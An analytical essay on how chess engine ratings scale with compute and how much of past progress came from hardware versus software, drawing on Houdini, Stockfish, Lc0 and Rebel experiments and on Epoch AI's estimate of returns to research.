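Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) does far more calculation per node than Stockfish because it evaluates positions with a large neural network, which also guides the search. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (August 2020), Hippke found that Lc0's strength fell considerably more than Stockfish 8's on slow machines, especially without a graphics processor. Lc0 played at a rating of about 3000 on a Pentium 200 under tournament conditions, and Stockfish 8 reached that level with about half the compute. Some older machines could not run the larger networks at all.

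Meloni counted nodes instead and concluded that Lc0 scales better than Stockfish 13, at least up to 10,000 nodes a move. The two findings are compatible because an engine with a steep curve gains a lot when it speeds up and loses a lot when it slows down. Lc0 was rated above 2200 at one node a move and around 3000 at 100, a gain of roughly 120 points per doubling. Its curve nearly flattened beyond 10,000 nodes, though Meloni's hardware limited the test to 100,000. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, reported gains of only 1 to 7 points per doubling above 400,000 nodes for one of Leela's early networks.

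A newer result shows the same trend, though less dramatically. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small engine of the same general kind in two and a half days on eight graphics cards and rated it against Stockfish 13. It played at 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches a move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. From 100 searches upward, the gain per doubling falls from 141 points to 57 and then to 41. The ratings for the deepest searches may be slightly low, because Braun saved time by running up to sixteen lines of search in parallel, which can reduce search quality somewhat.

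### Which curve fits

The Houdini ladder doesn't fit the log model, which assumes that each doubling of compute adds the same amount of rating. The same program gains four times as much from a doubling at 2,000 nodes as from one at 4 million.

A log-log curve correctly predicts that each doubling of compute adds less rating than the last. If n counts the doublings since the reference level C₀, the gain from the next one falls roughly as 1/n. When compute is counted in plain nodes, so that C₀ is one node, the curve predicts that the gain halves between the ends of Houdini's ladder, but the actual gain falls by more than that. Fitting C₀ to the data gives a better match, with C₀ at around 100 nodes and a typical error of about 13 points a rung. The fitted curve is too high on the first rung, too low on the next four and too high again on the last three.

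A geometric decline fits better. The gain falls from 303 points to 79 over ten steps, an average drop of 12.6% per step. A least-squares fit through all twelve rungs gives 12%, with a typical error of 6 points, about what chance would produce in that many games. The developers' two slopes for Stockfish happen to show a similar decline. They fall from 146 points in 10-second games to 99 in 60-second games, which is 14% per doubling over about 2.6 doublings.

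Laskos offered a third curve as a rule of thumb, in which doubling from N nodes gains 18,100/(ln N)² points. The gain per doubling falls faster than on the log-log curve and more slowly than on the geometric one.

| Doubling that starts from (nodes a move) | Houdini 3, measured | Geometric, 12% a step | Laskos's rule | Log-log, C₀ = 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 303 | 307 | 313 | 317 |
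| 16,000 | 208 | 208 | 193 | 195 |
| 128,000 | 136 | 142 | 131 | 141 |
| 1 million | 93 | 96 | 95 | 110 |
| 4 million | 78 | 74 | 78 | 96 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | | 27 | 42 | 64 |
| Ceiling on the CCRL scale of the time | | about 3,540 | about 4,550 | none |

The last two rows show that the ladder does little to constrain estimates of future gains. If each gain is 88% of the one before, all the gains after the 78-point one add up to about 540 points. Houdini 3 had a CCRL rating of 3170 at 40 moves in 40 minutes, which another forum member estimated at around 65 million nodes a move. Further doublings from there would add about 370 points under the 88% rule, putting the ceiling near 3540. The same forum member summed Laskos's rule over 50 million doublings and got between 4540 and 4590. Laskos's preferred fit, a more flexible formula with three constants, gave 4870. By 2016, in a thread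 about the engine Komodo called *Doubling of time control*, Laskos was guessing that doublings would stop helping at 3700 to 3800.

I wouldn't put much weight on any of these figures as the rating of perfect chess, because they extrapolate all the way to perfect play from one program's curve, measured over twelve doublings. The lowest figure, where the geometric curve for Houdini levels off, already looks too low. Hippke gives Stockfish 13 a rating of 3630 at 17.5 million nodes a move on a later edition of the CCRL list, which is above that level if the two editions of the list are roughly comparable.

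Hippke fitted a double logarithm to the combined Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3 data, attributing one logarithm to the exponential growth of compute over time and the other to that of the search tree. The constants depend on the engine, but Hippke expected them to be similar for engines of the same era, and expected future engines to have the same curve shifted towards higher compute. Hippke's statement that the gain approaches zero as compute increases is true of the gain per doubling, but under a double logarithm the total gain still grows without limit.

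If each ply multiplies the nodes by a constant, depth is proportional to the logarithm of the nodes, so the log-log model implies that rating rises with the logarithm of depth. Going from 5 plies to 10 should then add as much rating as going from 10 to 20, and the gain from one extra ply should be inversely proportional to the depth. *Experiments* has a table that can be used to test this. ProDeo, an engine that the page calls old-fashioned, gained 244 points from its fifth ply, 142 from its ninth and 76 from its fifteenth. Multiplying each gain by the average of the depths before and after the extra ply gives nearly constant products of 1,098, 1,207 and 1,102. Stockfish 9 gained 254 points from its ninth ply, 70 from its fifteenth and 28 from its twenty-fifth, and the products drop from about 2,160 to 1,015 to 690. Some of that drop occurs because Stockfish discards more moves the deeper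 it goes, so each extra ply multiplies the nodes by less. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, version 15.1 at depth 50 considers only about 1.5 moves per ply on average. Still, the log-log model seems to fit ProDeo better than it fits a modern engine.

These fits also allow a fairer answer to gwern. They rule out a plain logarithm, at least for a fixed program playing itself, but not a power law. A geometric decline in the gain per doubling means that the rating approaches a ceiling along a power law, with the remaining distance proportional to compute to the power −0.19. Practitioners were right that Houdini's curve was bending, but it was far from flat, with a doubling adding 78 points.

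### Why the gains shrink

Draws are the most visible cause. They rose from 16% of the games in Houdini's first match to 64% in its last. A draw pulls the score towards 50% whichever side played better. If 90% of games are draws, even a player that wins all the others scores only 55%, a lead of 35 Elo. The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing result that amounts to a lead of only 60 Elo.

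Counting wins per loss, without draws, partly separates the two effects. Houdini with doubled nodes won about 11 games per loss at the bottom of the ladder, about 5 by the sixth rung, and about 4 by the twelfth. From the sixth rung to the twelfth, the Elo gain halved from 156 points to 78, but the win-loss ratio, expressed in Elo, fell by only 14%. Most of the decline in Elo gain over those rungs therefore came from the increase in draws. Stockfish 9 behaved differently in the tests on the *Experiments* page. Its share of draws rose only from 55% to 67%, while its wins per loss fell from about 5 to a little over 2. Laskos could not tell whether Houdini's ratio would keep falling or level off, and Stockfish's longer games suggest that it keeps falling.

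More draws might mean that play is closer to perfect, since two perfect players would presumably draw every game. H. G. Muller, a regular on the forum, argued that players could reach this point before they are perfect. *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* quotes him as saying that past a certain quality "you might be able to draw no matter how much better your opponent is". An engine could then keep improving without its rating rising. In *Doubling of time control*, another forum member made a similar complaint about Komodo 9.3, arguing that the rating scale is flawed because it barely registers the difference between a second's thought and an hour's, even though the hour produces clearly better moves.

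Databases of engine games fit Muller's account. In CCRL's games at 40 moves in 4 minutes, *Experiments* finds 44% draws among engines rated above 2800 and 67% among those above 3400. In five superfinals of TCEC, a championship played on powerful hardware at long time controls, 89% of the games were draws. Testers can instead use openings that give one side a clear advantage, so that the defender must play well to draw. The Stockfish FAQ notes that such openings reduce draws and enlarge rating differences. The measured rating gain from compute therefore depends on the choice of openings. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass gives the opinion that today's top engines gain almost nothing from doubled speed, which may be nearly true when games start from balanced openings.

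In Connect Four and Pentago, which computers can play perfectly, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute until it reaches a real ceiling, perfect play. Houdini's curve instead bends from the start, more than a thousand points below the top engines. The comparison is loose because the paper varies development compute and takes the best program at each level, while a chess ladder uses the same program throughout, including at speeds its programmers never had in mind.

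The third candidate is tuning. A reader of Hippke's post, surprised at how flat the Stockfish 8 curve already was at a million nodes a move, asked whether programmers were optimising for smaller searches. Hippke replied that there are incentives in both directions. Competitions with up to 90 minutes a side reward strength at many millions of nodes a move, but developers need thousands of games to test each change, so they use very fast games, at a few million nodes a move. Nobody optimises for searches below that range, so performance there is incidental.

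The low end of the ladder does show signs of this neglect. When *Experiments* set ProDeo against Stockfish 8 at equal depth, ProDeo scored 92% at four plies, 58% at nine, 44% at ten and 30% at twelve. Stockfish discards so many moves that its shallow searches are poor, and it benefits from discarding them only when it can search deeply. Tuning for large searches thus weakens the engine at small ones and makes the bottom of its curve steeper. The evidence for the top end is thinner. Relative to the other engines on each of CEGT's lists from April 2018, Stockfish 9 is rated 5 points higher in games five times as long, and Houdini 6 is rated 17 points lower. The ratings of less optimised rivals move by 50 or 100 points, and those of the leading engines would too if they were badly tuned for longer games.

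### How self-play inflates the differences

All of these ladders except Braun's and part of Meloni's match an engine against itself. Two copies of one program evaluate positions the same way and have the same weaknesses, so the copy with more compute finds nearly everything the other finds plus a little more, and can consistently refute its plans. Against a different engine, some losses come from misjudging a type of position, which an extra ply of search may not fix, so the same doubling adds fewer rating points. *Time odds matches*, which gave one copy of Stockfish 14 up to sixteen times as long as another, calls the resulting ratings "imaginary" for this reason, and first played Stockfish against three close competitors to find out where the scale should start.

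Braun's matches allow a rough estimate of the inflation, because his engine played Stockfish 13 at two node limits for each of its own settings. With 100 searches a move, it scored 65% against Stockfish at 5,000 nodes and 48% against Stockfish at 10,000. By these scores, the doubling made Stockfish 121 points stronger. The published calibration he used, inferred from his ratings, puts the same two limits 250 points apart. Over all five pairs of limits, the calibration gives 970 points and his matches give 630, about two thirds as much. The gap is too large to be sampling error. A calibration that relied heavily on Stockfish playing itself would explain it, and so might a difference in style between the two engines.

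The inflation also affects the apparent shape of the curve. Braun reports a gain of 189 points from 1,000 searches to 10,000, and of 137 from 10,000 to 100,000. Both figures depend on the calibration. Comparing scores against the same opponent avoids this dependence. Against Stockfish at 50,000 nodes, the first tenfold increase raised the score from 45% to 65%, a gain of 142 points. Against Stockfish at 100,000 nodes, the second tenfold increase raised it from 52% to 70%, a gain of 133. With a standard error of about 36 points on each, the two gains are statistically indistinguishable, at a little over 40 points per doubling. If self-play inflates gains more at low compute than at high compute, some of the decline in Houdini's gains comes from the method, and the true gain per doubling declines less than the self-play results suggest.

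## How fast chess software improves, and what drives it

CCRL's single-processor list can be used to measure the time term because old and new programs on it run with nearly the same compute per move. In December 2024, Banks's *Progress over the last 18 years* compared two engines on that list. Spike 1.1, which won CCRL's first amateur championship in 2006, was rated 2690, and Stockfish 17 was rated about 950 points higher, a gain of 53 points a year. Another forum member replied that the gap on CEGT's list was more than 1,100 points, or 61 a year. The two groups calculate their ratings with different programs, which may explain part of the disagreement.

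Both figures probably overstate the pace of the best software, since Spike was the 2006 amateur champion and not the strongest engine that year. They are also averages over 18 years, so they can't show whether the pace was steady.

### Points per year, period by period

| Period | Older and newer program | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2024 | Spike 1.1, Stockfish 17 | 950 | 53 |
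| December 2010 to October 2012 | Houdini 1.5, Houdini 3 | 36 | 20 |
| November 2017 to February 2021 | Houdini 6.03, Stockfish 13 | 133 | 41 |
| November 2018 to January 2020 | Stockfish 10, Stockfish 11 | 50 | 44 |
| April 2022 to January 2026 | Stockfish 15, a version just before Stockfish 18 | 95 | 25 |
| January to September 2026 | Stockfish 18, Stockfish 19 | up to 44 | about 75 |

The rows come from different testers, so small differences between them mean little. The Houdini row uses the single-processor ratings in *The grand unified rating list 2013-05-12* (2013), where Houdini 2.0 had gained nothing on version 1.5. The 133 points come from a tournament by SCCT (2021), another group of testers, in which each engine played 440 games. Stockfish's developers reported the 50 points for version 11 themselves. A poster in the forum thread *Smoothing SF progress of nextchessmove* called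 the progress between versions 10 and 11 very nearly linear, apart from a faulty version that briefly lowered the rating by 100 points.

The developers' figures for Stockfish's progress since 2022 are higher than the independent ones. The developers claim up to 50 points for version 16 over version 15, up to 46 more for version 17, and another 46 for version 18, or 142 in total. Schröder (2026), in *Diary STC rating list*, ran 3,000 fast games between Stockfish 15 and the version of 11 January 2026, three weeks before the release of Stockfish 18. Stockfish 15 won 150 and drew about 1,900, for a score of 37%, which puts it 95 points behind. The CEDR rating list, as charted in *Stockfish* (2024), shows a similar pace, with a gain of 24 points between version 15.1 of December 2022 and version 16.1 of early 2024. The developers' "up to" figures are their best results, and openings that reduce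 draws would also enlarge them.

Version 19 appeared at most seven months after version 18, and the Stockfish project claims it gained up to 44 points, which would be the fastest pace in the table. Banks reported that CCRL was only starting to test it on 5 September, so the claim still needs an outside check.

The longest continuous record covers Stockfish alone. *Estimating Idea Production* found that the engine's efficiency grew by 55% a year between 2013 and 2024, meaning that each year it needed about 35% less calculation for the same strength. By the paper's conversion factor, that is 63 points a year. Some of this gain was catching up with Houdini 3, which led Stockfish 2.3.1 by 105 points in March 2013, with both on four processors, according to CCRL's fast list in *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4*. Without those 105 points, the pace drops to about 53 a year. The paper's estimate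 also rests on matches of Stockfish against itself. Gary Linscott, who created the project's testing system, welcomed the independent ratings in *Progress of Stockfish in the LS-ratinglist* for that reason.

Chess software ratings have risen steeply in bursts, one of them in 2020, and more slowly in between. Laskos, in the thread *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, thought only the steps from Rybka 1 to Rybka 3 had matched Stockfish's early pace under the new testing system. Grace found progress smooth from the 1960s until about 2008 and uneven in the five years after that. A constant b of about 50 points a year fits the whole span from 2006 to 2024, but on independent lists the rate since 2022 looks closer to 25.

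CCRL's lists don't reach back to the 1990s, so evidence about that decade comes from running modern engines with less compute. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 still plays at a rating of about 3000 with the compute of a 300 MHz Pentium II from 1997. Using Hippke's measurements, Christiano concluded that Stockfish 8, from 2016, could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the compute that the winner, Fritz, used. That is a difference of 5.6 doublings. If each doubling was worth 100 to 200 points, as the Houdini ladder suggests for small searches, software added about 27 to 54 points a year over those 21 years.

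### Searching deeper with the same nodes

Much of this gain comes from examining fewer moves. Alpha-beta pruning is safe because it skips only positions that cannot change the result. Later methods risk skipping positions that matter. In null-move pruning, the engine lets the side to move pass and runs a shallow search. If the position is still too good for the opponent to have allowed it, the engine drops the branch, on the assumption that a real move would do at least as well as passing. The assumption fails in positions where every available move does harm, so programmers switch the method off in many endgames. Late move reductions carry a similar risk because they search unpromising moves less deeply.

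A rough calculation shows why skipping moves is worth the risk. Suppose an engine can search ten million nodes. If each ply multiplies the nodes by six, it reaches a depth of nine plies, and if each ply only doubles them, it reaches 23. The second engine skips some moves within those 23 plies, so it will sometimes miss a strong reply that the first would find, but it searches the important lines much more deeply. This kind of improvement raises the rating on fixed hardware with no extra computation.

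### Tuning by very many games

Every such rule contains numbers that someone has to choose, such as how many plies to cut from a late move. Michael Chaly, a Stockfish developer, wrote in the thread *The future of computer chess* that the first reasonably thorough tuning of Stockfish's search constants gained about 15 points with no other change to the code. The engine was already heavily tuned at the time. Chaly thought it would have been a miracle if the numbers in 1960s programs had been anywhere near their best values.

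Stockfish's developers use a system called Fishtest to choose these numbers and almost everything else. When a programmer submits a change, volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one until the results favour either "no gain" or "a small gain" by odds of about 19 to 1. The number of games depends on how clear the difference is.

It is often hard to tell whether a change has made a chess program stronger without playing tens of thousands of games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458* (2026) records a test of a small speed improvement in which the new version won 68,379 games, lost 67,747 and drew 126,754, an advantage of 0.8 Elo points over 262,880 games. Next Chess Move also lists a set of retuned constants from the same day that passed two tests at very long time limits, gaining about 4 points over 21,424 games and 3 points over 33,410.

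A few hundred games are too few to reveal an improvement of 0.8 points, but fifty such improvements make 40 points if their gains add up. Fishtest made ideas with such small gains worth trying, because it let programmers keep the changes that helped and reject those that only sounded sensible.

### The neural-network evaluation

NNUE is the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu devised it for shogi, or Japanese chess, and Stockfish adopted it on 6 August 2020. It replaced handwritten, hand-tuned evaluation rules with a small network trained to evaluate positions from a very large number of examples. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search, which now used better evaluations of the positions at the bottom of the search tree.

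Neural networks had been too slow for engines like Stockfish, which evaluate millions of positions a second. NNUE saves time in its first and largest layer, which adds up a list of weights for each piece on each square. A typical move changes only one or two pieces, so the engine can subtract the weights for the old square and add those for the new one instead of recalculating the whole sum. The later layers are small enough to run on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. Each position still takes longer to evaluate than it did with the old method, so the engine plays better only if the more accurate evaluation makes up for a shallower search.

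It did so comfortably. Stockfish's testers played 40,000 games at their longer time limits that August, and Chess Programming Wiki notes that the rating curve rose sharply after the merger. Other engines also gained. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* rates Dragon, the version of Komodo with such a network, more than 100 points above the best Komodo without one. Meloni's test of Stockfish 13 with and without its network found a similar difference.

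Stockfish's developers continued to work on its network after the first version. Stockfish 19 uses a network design numbered 16, with inputs that describe pairs of pawns, and the developers trained it to account for the rounding of its weights to small whole numbers.

### What the years stand for

The variable t in the model counts calendar years, but programs improve because programmers work on them, using other people's ideas and computers to test changes. The time term combines the effects of all three, and it is a straight line only if their combined effect is steady.

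Grace points out that even when a chess program has a single author, nobody knows how many of its ideas came from the wider community. One source of shared ideas was Fruit, whose author published the source code of version 2.1 in June 2005. In *The future of computer chess*, Ronald de Man, known for his endgame tables, credits that release with some of the progress since. He also cites a match that Fruit 2.1 lost heavily to a Stockfish version from April 2020, before NNUE, despite having 1,000 times as much thinking time. Both programs ran on one core of the same modern machine.

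Chris Whittington, another chess programmer, objected that much of this progress was possible only because memory had grown and computers had become fast enough for new methods to work. De Man replied that his computer had two gigabytes of memory in 2005, far more than that version of Stockfish would need. Chaly's example is also evidence against memory as the main explanation, since four-kilobyte programs written for a tournament have reached about 3000 on CCRL's scale. But their programmers worked on modern computers and could draw on decades of published ideas.

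De Man did accept that hardware had "enabled" the progress in two ways, through the internet and through the ability to test changes in many fast games. Suppose a game at Fishtest's short time limit, 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, lasts 60 moves and both players use all their time. The 262,880 games for that 0.8-point improvement would then take one processor core about 97 days. Fishtest runs on tens of thousands of cores, according to the Stockfish project, and ten thousand of them could finish the test in a quarter of an hour.

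Training also uses development compute. Stockfish 19's networks learned from hundreds of billions of positions, all of which the developers had rescored with a strong Leela network. Leela's volunteers trained its networks on graphics processors, so a program that runs on a phone benefits from some of that computation. On a rating list with fixed hardware, the whole gain in strength from this training counts as software progress.

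John Kominek, in the same thread, calls Fishtest "effectively a supercomputer cluster" and says that today's Stockfish would not exist if its developers had been restricted to iPhones. He thinks hardware and software form a causal loop that nobody can fully separate. Christiano saw the same problem when he proposed his experiment in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He wanted to exclude any knowledge that took more compute to produce than the older programmers had available, or at least to measure its influence, because including it could greatly overstate what human research achieved.

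Shulman makes a more general version of this argument in the thread where Steiner posted his formula. He describes progress in AI as a function of compute, human research effort and serial time. More compute improves results directly. It also improves them indirectly, by letting researchers run more experiments, refine the evaluation functions of chess programs and train neural networks, and by making algorithms that suit large computers more attractive. Because compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and human labour by only a few, Shulman attributes more of the progress to hardware than to the growth in human labour.

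Another commenter replied that constant labour does not mean constant algorithms. A team that never grows still improves its program every year, so labour determines the speed of software progress rather than its level. This is correct, and it is exactly what the time term describes. But Shulman's main point still holds, because the speed also depends on how many experiments the team can run.

### The returns to research effort

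Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI tried to measure that dependence in *Estimating Idea Production*. They used a standard equation from the economics of growth:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of Stockfish, I is the effort going into it, and θ is a constant. The left side is the yearly growth rate of efficiency. The exponent λ gives the effect of extra effort on that rate, and β describes how much harder improvements become as the program gets better. The researchers measured effort by the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day.

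The estimates were 0.39 for λ (standard error 0.08) and 0.48 for β (standard error 0.07). These values imply that Stockfish would improve about 31% faster with twice as many tests, and that each doubling of its efficiency would slow progress by 28% if the amount of testing stayed the same.

Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research effort, r, which is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. If effort grows exponentially for long enough, the growth rate of efficiency settles at r times that of effort. The number of tests grew by about 23% a year, which implies long-run efficiency growth of about 19% a year, compared with 55% a year for Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. By the paper's conversion, Stockfish's improvement would slow from 63 rating points a year to about 24.

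If the number of tests stays constant, A^β grows linearly with time in the equation, so the rating grows only with the logarithm of time. With these exponents, each doubling of the years adds about 210 points, and sustaining 63 points a year indefinitely would require the number of tests to grow by about 70% a year. A linear time term therefore assumes exponentially growing effort, much of it computer time in this case.

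The estimate has weak points. The researchers found a statistically significant effect of testing on progress (p = 0.004), but including that effect in a model only slightly improved its predictions for the last fifth of the data. Causation may also be reversed, with volunteers lending more computers when progress looks promising. Simply dividing the two growth rates, 55% by 23%, gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value, because this method assumes that growth has already settled.

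Another concern is that the paper converts rating to efficiency by counting every doubling of compute as 99 points. If a doubling adds fewer points to recent versions, each point they gain represents a larger improvement in efficiency than the paper assumes. The difficulty of further improvements would then be rising more slowly than the fitted β implies, and r would be higher.

In models where software carries out its own research, a value above 1 means that progress can accelerate with no extra hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* says the chess estimate is just below 1 but does not rule out a value above it. It also warns that software progress might be harder if hardware stopped improving.

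### Slowing near perfect play

Forum members disagree about whether gains must shrink as engines approach the rating ceiling. In the thread that Banks started, Graham Laight inferred from charts of draw rates that a player becomes unbeatable at a rating of around 4200, about 560 points above Stockfish at the time. Dann Corbit expected Stockfish's next 50 points to take two years, half the average pace since 2006. Whittington disagreed that strength gets inherently harder to add. He argued that improvements are easy when programmers know how to make them, and that ratings look fairly linear against time or work.

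Draws make the gain from better software look smaller, just as they do with the gain from compute. In Schröder's test, the January 2026 version of Stockfish won 6.6 games for every loss against nine opponents, but it drew 62% of its games, so its rating lead was only 100 points.

Measuring progress by thinking time avoids some of this problem. Fruit's defeat means that software became at least 1,000 times more efficient in 15 years, or at least 59% a year. Stockfish's developers say that version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. Those versions are a little over three years apart, which gives about 76% a year. Both comparisons are rough, but they show no slowdown in efficiency gains while yearly rating gains fell.

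The two trends are consistent if better software acts like a faster computer. Growth of 76% a year is about 0.8 doublings a year, and at tens of millions of nodes a move, each doubling adds 14 to 50 points to Stockfish's rating. That implies a gain of 11 to 41 points a year, which includes the 25 found in independent testing. If software does act this way, b falls along with the Elo gain per doubling instead of staying constant, and diminishing returns to compute no longer shift the balance towards software.

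Grace notes that progress slowing by one measure is always accelerating by another. A linear time term may therefore fit ratings over a decade or so and still be the wrong functional form. Stockfish's rating would reach Laight's figure of 4200 in 11 years if it rose 50 points a year from its 2024 level, or in 22 years at 25 points a year.

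## Dividing past progress between hardware and software

Multiplying Elo per doubling by the number of doublings gives hardware's contribution to past progress, and comparing programs on equal hardware gives software's. People have published such divisions for chess since at least 2010, and their estimates of hardware's share range from 23% to about 70%. Some of the disagreement comes from poor data, but much of it would remain with perfect data because the estimates cover different years and levels of play, and not all are shares of the same total.

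### Four ratings and two orders

The most direct test uses an old program and a new one, and runs each on an old machine and on a new machine. Hippke proposed this in the comments under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, with a computer and an engine from 1997 and a computer and an engine from 2021. These ratings are invented to show how it works:

| | Old machine | New machine |
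|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2000 | 2300 |
| New program | 2400 | 2900 |

The total gain is 900 points. Someone who upgrades the machine before the program gets 300 points from the machine and 600 from the program, so hardware's share is 33%. Someone who upgrades the program before the machine gets 400 points from the program and 500 from the machine, so hardware's share is 56%. Both calculations are correct. They differ by 200 points, which appear only when the new program runs on the new machine, and which go to whichever upgrade comes last. This quantity is the interaction:

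interaction = (new program, new machine) − (new program, old machine) − (old program, new machine) + (old program, old machine)

In the model Elo = f(C) + b·t, the interaction is zero for any f, because the new program leads the old one by the same number of points on both machines. Any difference between the hardware gains calculated in the two orders therefore measures how far the effects of compute and time are from additive.

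The interaction between hardware and software can be positive or negative. Adaptation makes it positive, because new programs then gain more from a faster computer than old ones do. It is negative if a better program acts like a faster computer and each doubling of compute adds less to the rating than the last. The new program is then further along the flattening curve, so the new machine adds less to its rating than to the old program's.

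Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) faced the same problem with image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* and used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of upgrades. With two factors, this splits the interaction equally, so hardware would get 400 of the 900 points in the example, or 44%. This is a reasonable way to get a single number, but that number doesn't show how much of the gain came from the interaction.

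### Christiano's two matches

Christiano wanted to separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He proposed measuring them in compute instead of rating points, using two tests. The first would measure how little compute the new engine needs to beat the old engine running on the old machine. The second would measure how much compute the old engine needs to compete with the new engine running on the new machine. In his made-up example, the new engine wins with 1% of the old machine's compute, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new machine's compute.

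He thought that slowing down the new engine would measure absolute improvement at the task programmers had designed the old one for. Speeding up the old engine would measure absolute improvement plus adaptation. He suggested using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship as the old engine, and the version of Stockfish that won TCEC's twentieth season as the new one. On the old machine, he would accept whichever modern engine plays best on tiny computers, though even that would understate software progress if programmers had stopped working on small machines. He also wanted the experimenter to match the old machine's memory and check the results against a third engine.

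Hippke had already slowed down a modern engine. Finding an old engine to speed up was harder, because Fritz did not support today's standard interface until version 7 in 2001.

Christiano roughly compared Fritz with Stockfish 8 and estimated that modern software would have cut the compute needed to win the 1995 championship by a factor of 50. He avoided later versions of Stockfish to exclude the compute used to train neural networks. Modern hardware would have made winning far more than 1,000 times cheaper. Software therefore contributed 5.6 doublings and hardware at least 10, so hardware's share was at least 64% of the total. By Hippke's figures, Stockfish 8 runs about 11,500 times faster on an AMD 5950X from 2021 than on a Pentium 75 from 1995. That factor gives hardware 13.5 doublings, or 71% of the total.

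By this measure, software mattered several times less than hardware. But Christiano thought software mattered far more for reaching the playing strength of 2015, because old programs scale up so poorly.

A flattening compute term produces this contrast even without adaptation. Suppose that an old program follows Houdini 3's curve, on Hippke's scale where Houdini plays at 3200 with 4 million nodes a move, and that a new program is 400 points stronger at every level of compute. On a machine where the old program plays at 1280, it needs about 2.5 times the compute to make up the 400 points, since the first doubling adds 303 points and a third of the next adds the rest. On a machine where it plays at 2800, it needs about 14 times the compute to make up the same 400 points.

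Above 3200, the compute needed to gain rating points depends on how one extends the curve. Gaining another 400 points takes about 25 times the compute on the log-log curve fitted to Houdini's ladder, and nearly 300 times on the geometric one. Twenty years of software progress at 50 points a year would open a gap of 1,000 points. On the log-log curve, the old program could close that gap with about 20,000 times the compute. On the geometric curve, no amount of compute would be enough, because all the remaining doublings together add only about 620 points. Fruit 2.1's heavy defeat by a 2020 version of Stockfish, even though Fruit had 1,000 times the thinking time, therefore does not prove adaptation either.

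Christiano's two matches would give different factors even if nobody had adapted software to bigger computers, so the difference between the factors doesn't measure how much programmers adapted it. The four ratings can show whether they did. The new program leads the old one by 400 points on both machines if the curve merely flattens, but by more on the new machine if programmers have adapted it to bigger computers.

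In image recognition, the estimated rate of software progress also depends on the chosen target. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that every 7.7 months, better algorithms halved the compute needed to train a program to 60% accuracy. For 88% accuracy, the compute needed halved every 0.7 months, because early methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach that accuracy.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

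In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. He chose a good processor from each year for under about $1,000, an Intel i7-4770K and an AMD 5950X. Stockfish searches 10 million nodes a second on the Intel processor and 78 million on the AMD, about eight times as many. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute closed 189 rating points of the gap between the two versions. It needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35.

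Hippke then divided the 189 points by two estimates of the gap between the versions. The gap was 379 points on CCRL's list, which makes hardware's share 50%, and 631 points in the developers' own tests, which makes it 30%. He concluded that compute explains 30 to 50% of progress in computer chess and better algorithms explain the rest.

These divisions use the wrong total. CCRL gives both versions about the same compute per move, and the developers also test versions against each other on equal terms, so neither rating gap includes the gain from the new processor. By CCRL's ratings, the full improvement from Stockfish 3 on the 2013 processor to Stockfish 13 on the 2021 processor is 568 points, 189 from hardware and 379 from software, which makes hardware's share 33%. With the developers' figure, the full improvement is 820 points and hardware's share is 23%.

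Treating better software as equivalent to more compute gives a check that does not depend on a rating list. The factor of 32 then counts as five doublings from software, and the new processor supplied three more, so hardware provided three of the eight, or 38%. This is fairly close to the 33% from CCRL's ratings but further from the 23% from the developers' tests, in which self-play inflates the gap.

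The new processor may have contributed fewer than 189 points. The AMD has sixteen cores and the Intel has four, but an engine gains less from extra cores than from an equal increase in thinking time. Software's 379 points also include some hardware progress, because training Stockfish 13's neural network took a lot of compute. In Meloni's test, the network added about 100 points. Without those points in software's total, hardware's share would be 189/468, or 40%.

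### Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13

To cover a longer span, Hippke used Rebel 6, which its author, Ed Schröder, had converted to the modern interface. An earlier version of Rebel won the world championship in 1992. On equal modern hardware, Stockfish 14 won all of the first 1,000 games, so Hippke could not estimate the rating gap from them. In a further 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on a rented server, Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest. From these games, Hippke calculated a gap of 941 ± 63 points.

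Hippke rated Stockfish 13 at 3630, which puts Rebel at 2689 on the modern machine. SSDF had rated Rebel at 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Hardware therefore added 274 of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the modern machine, or 23%. From both experiments, Hippke estimated compute's share at about 50% over 10 years and 22% over 25, and he attributed the decline to diminishing returns.

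About two thirds of that decline comes from using different denominators. Hippke divided by the full improvement in the Rebel comparison but by the gap on equal hardware in the Stockfish comparison. Dividing by the full improvement in both gives 33% for the shorter period and 23% for the longer one.

Diminishing returns to compute would also produce the opposite difference. Both periods end around 2021, so the longer one adds earlier years, when each doubling of compute raised ratings more. If software had progressed steadily while returns to compute diminished, hardware's share would be larger over 25 years than over 10.

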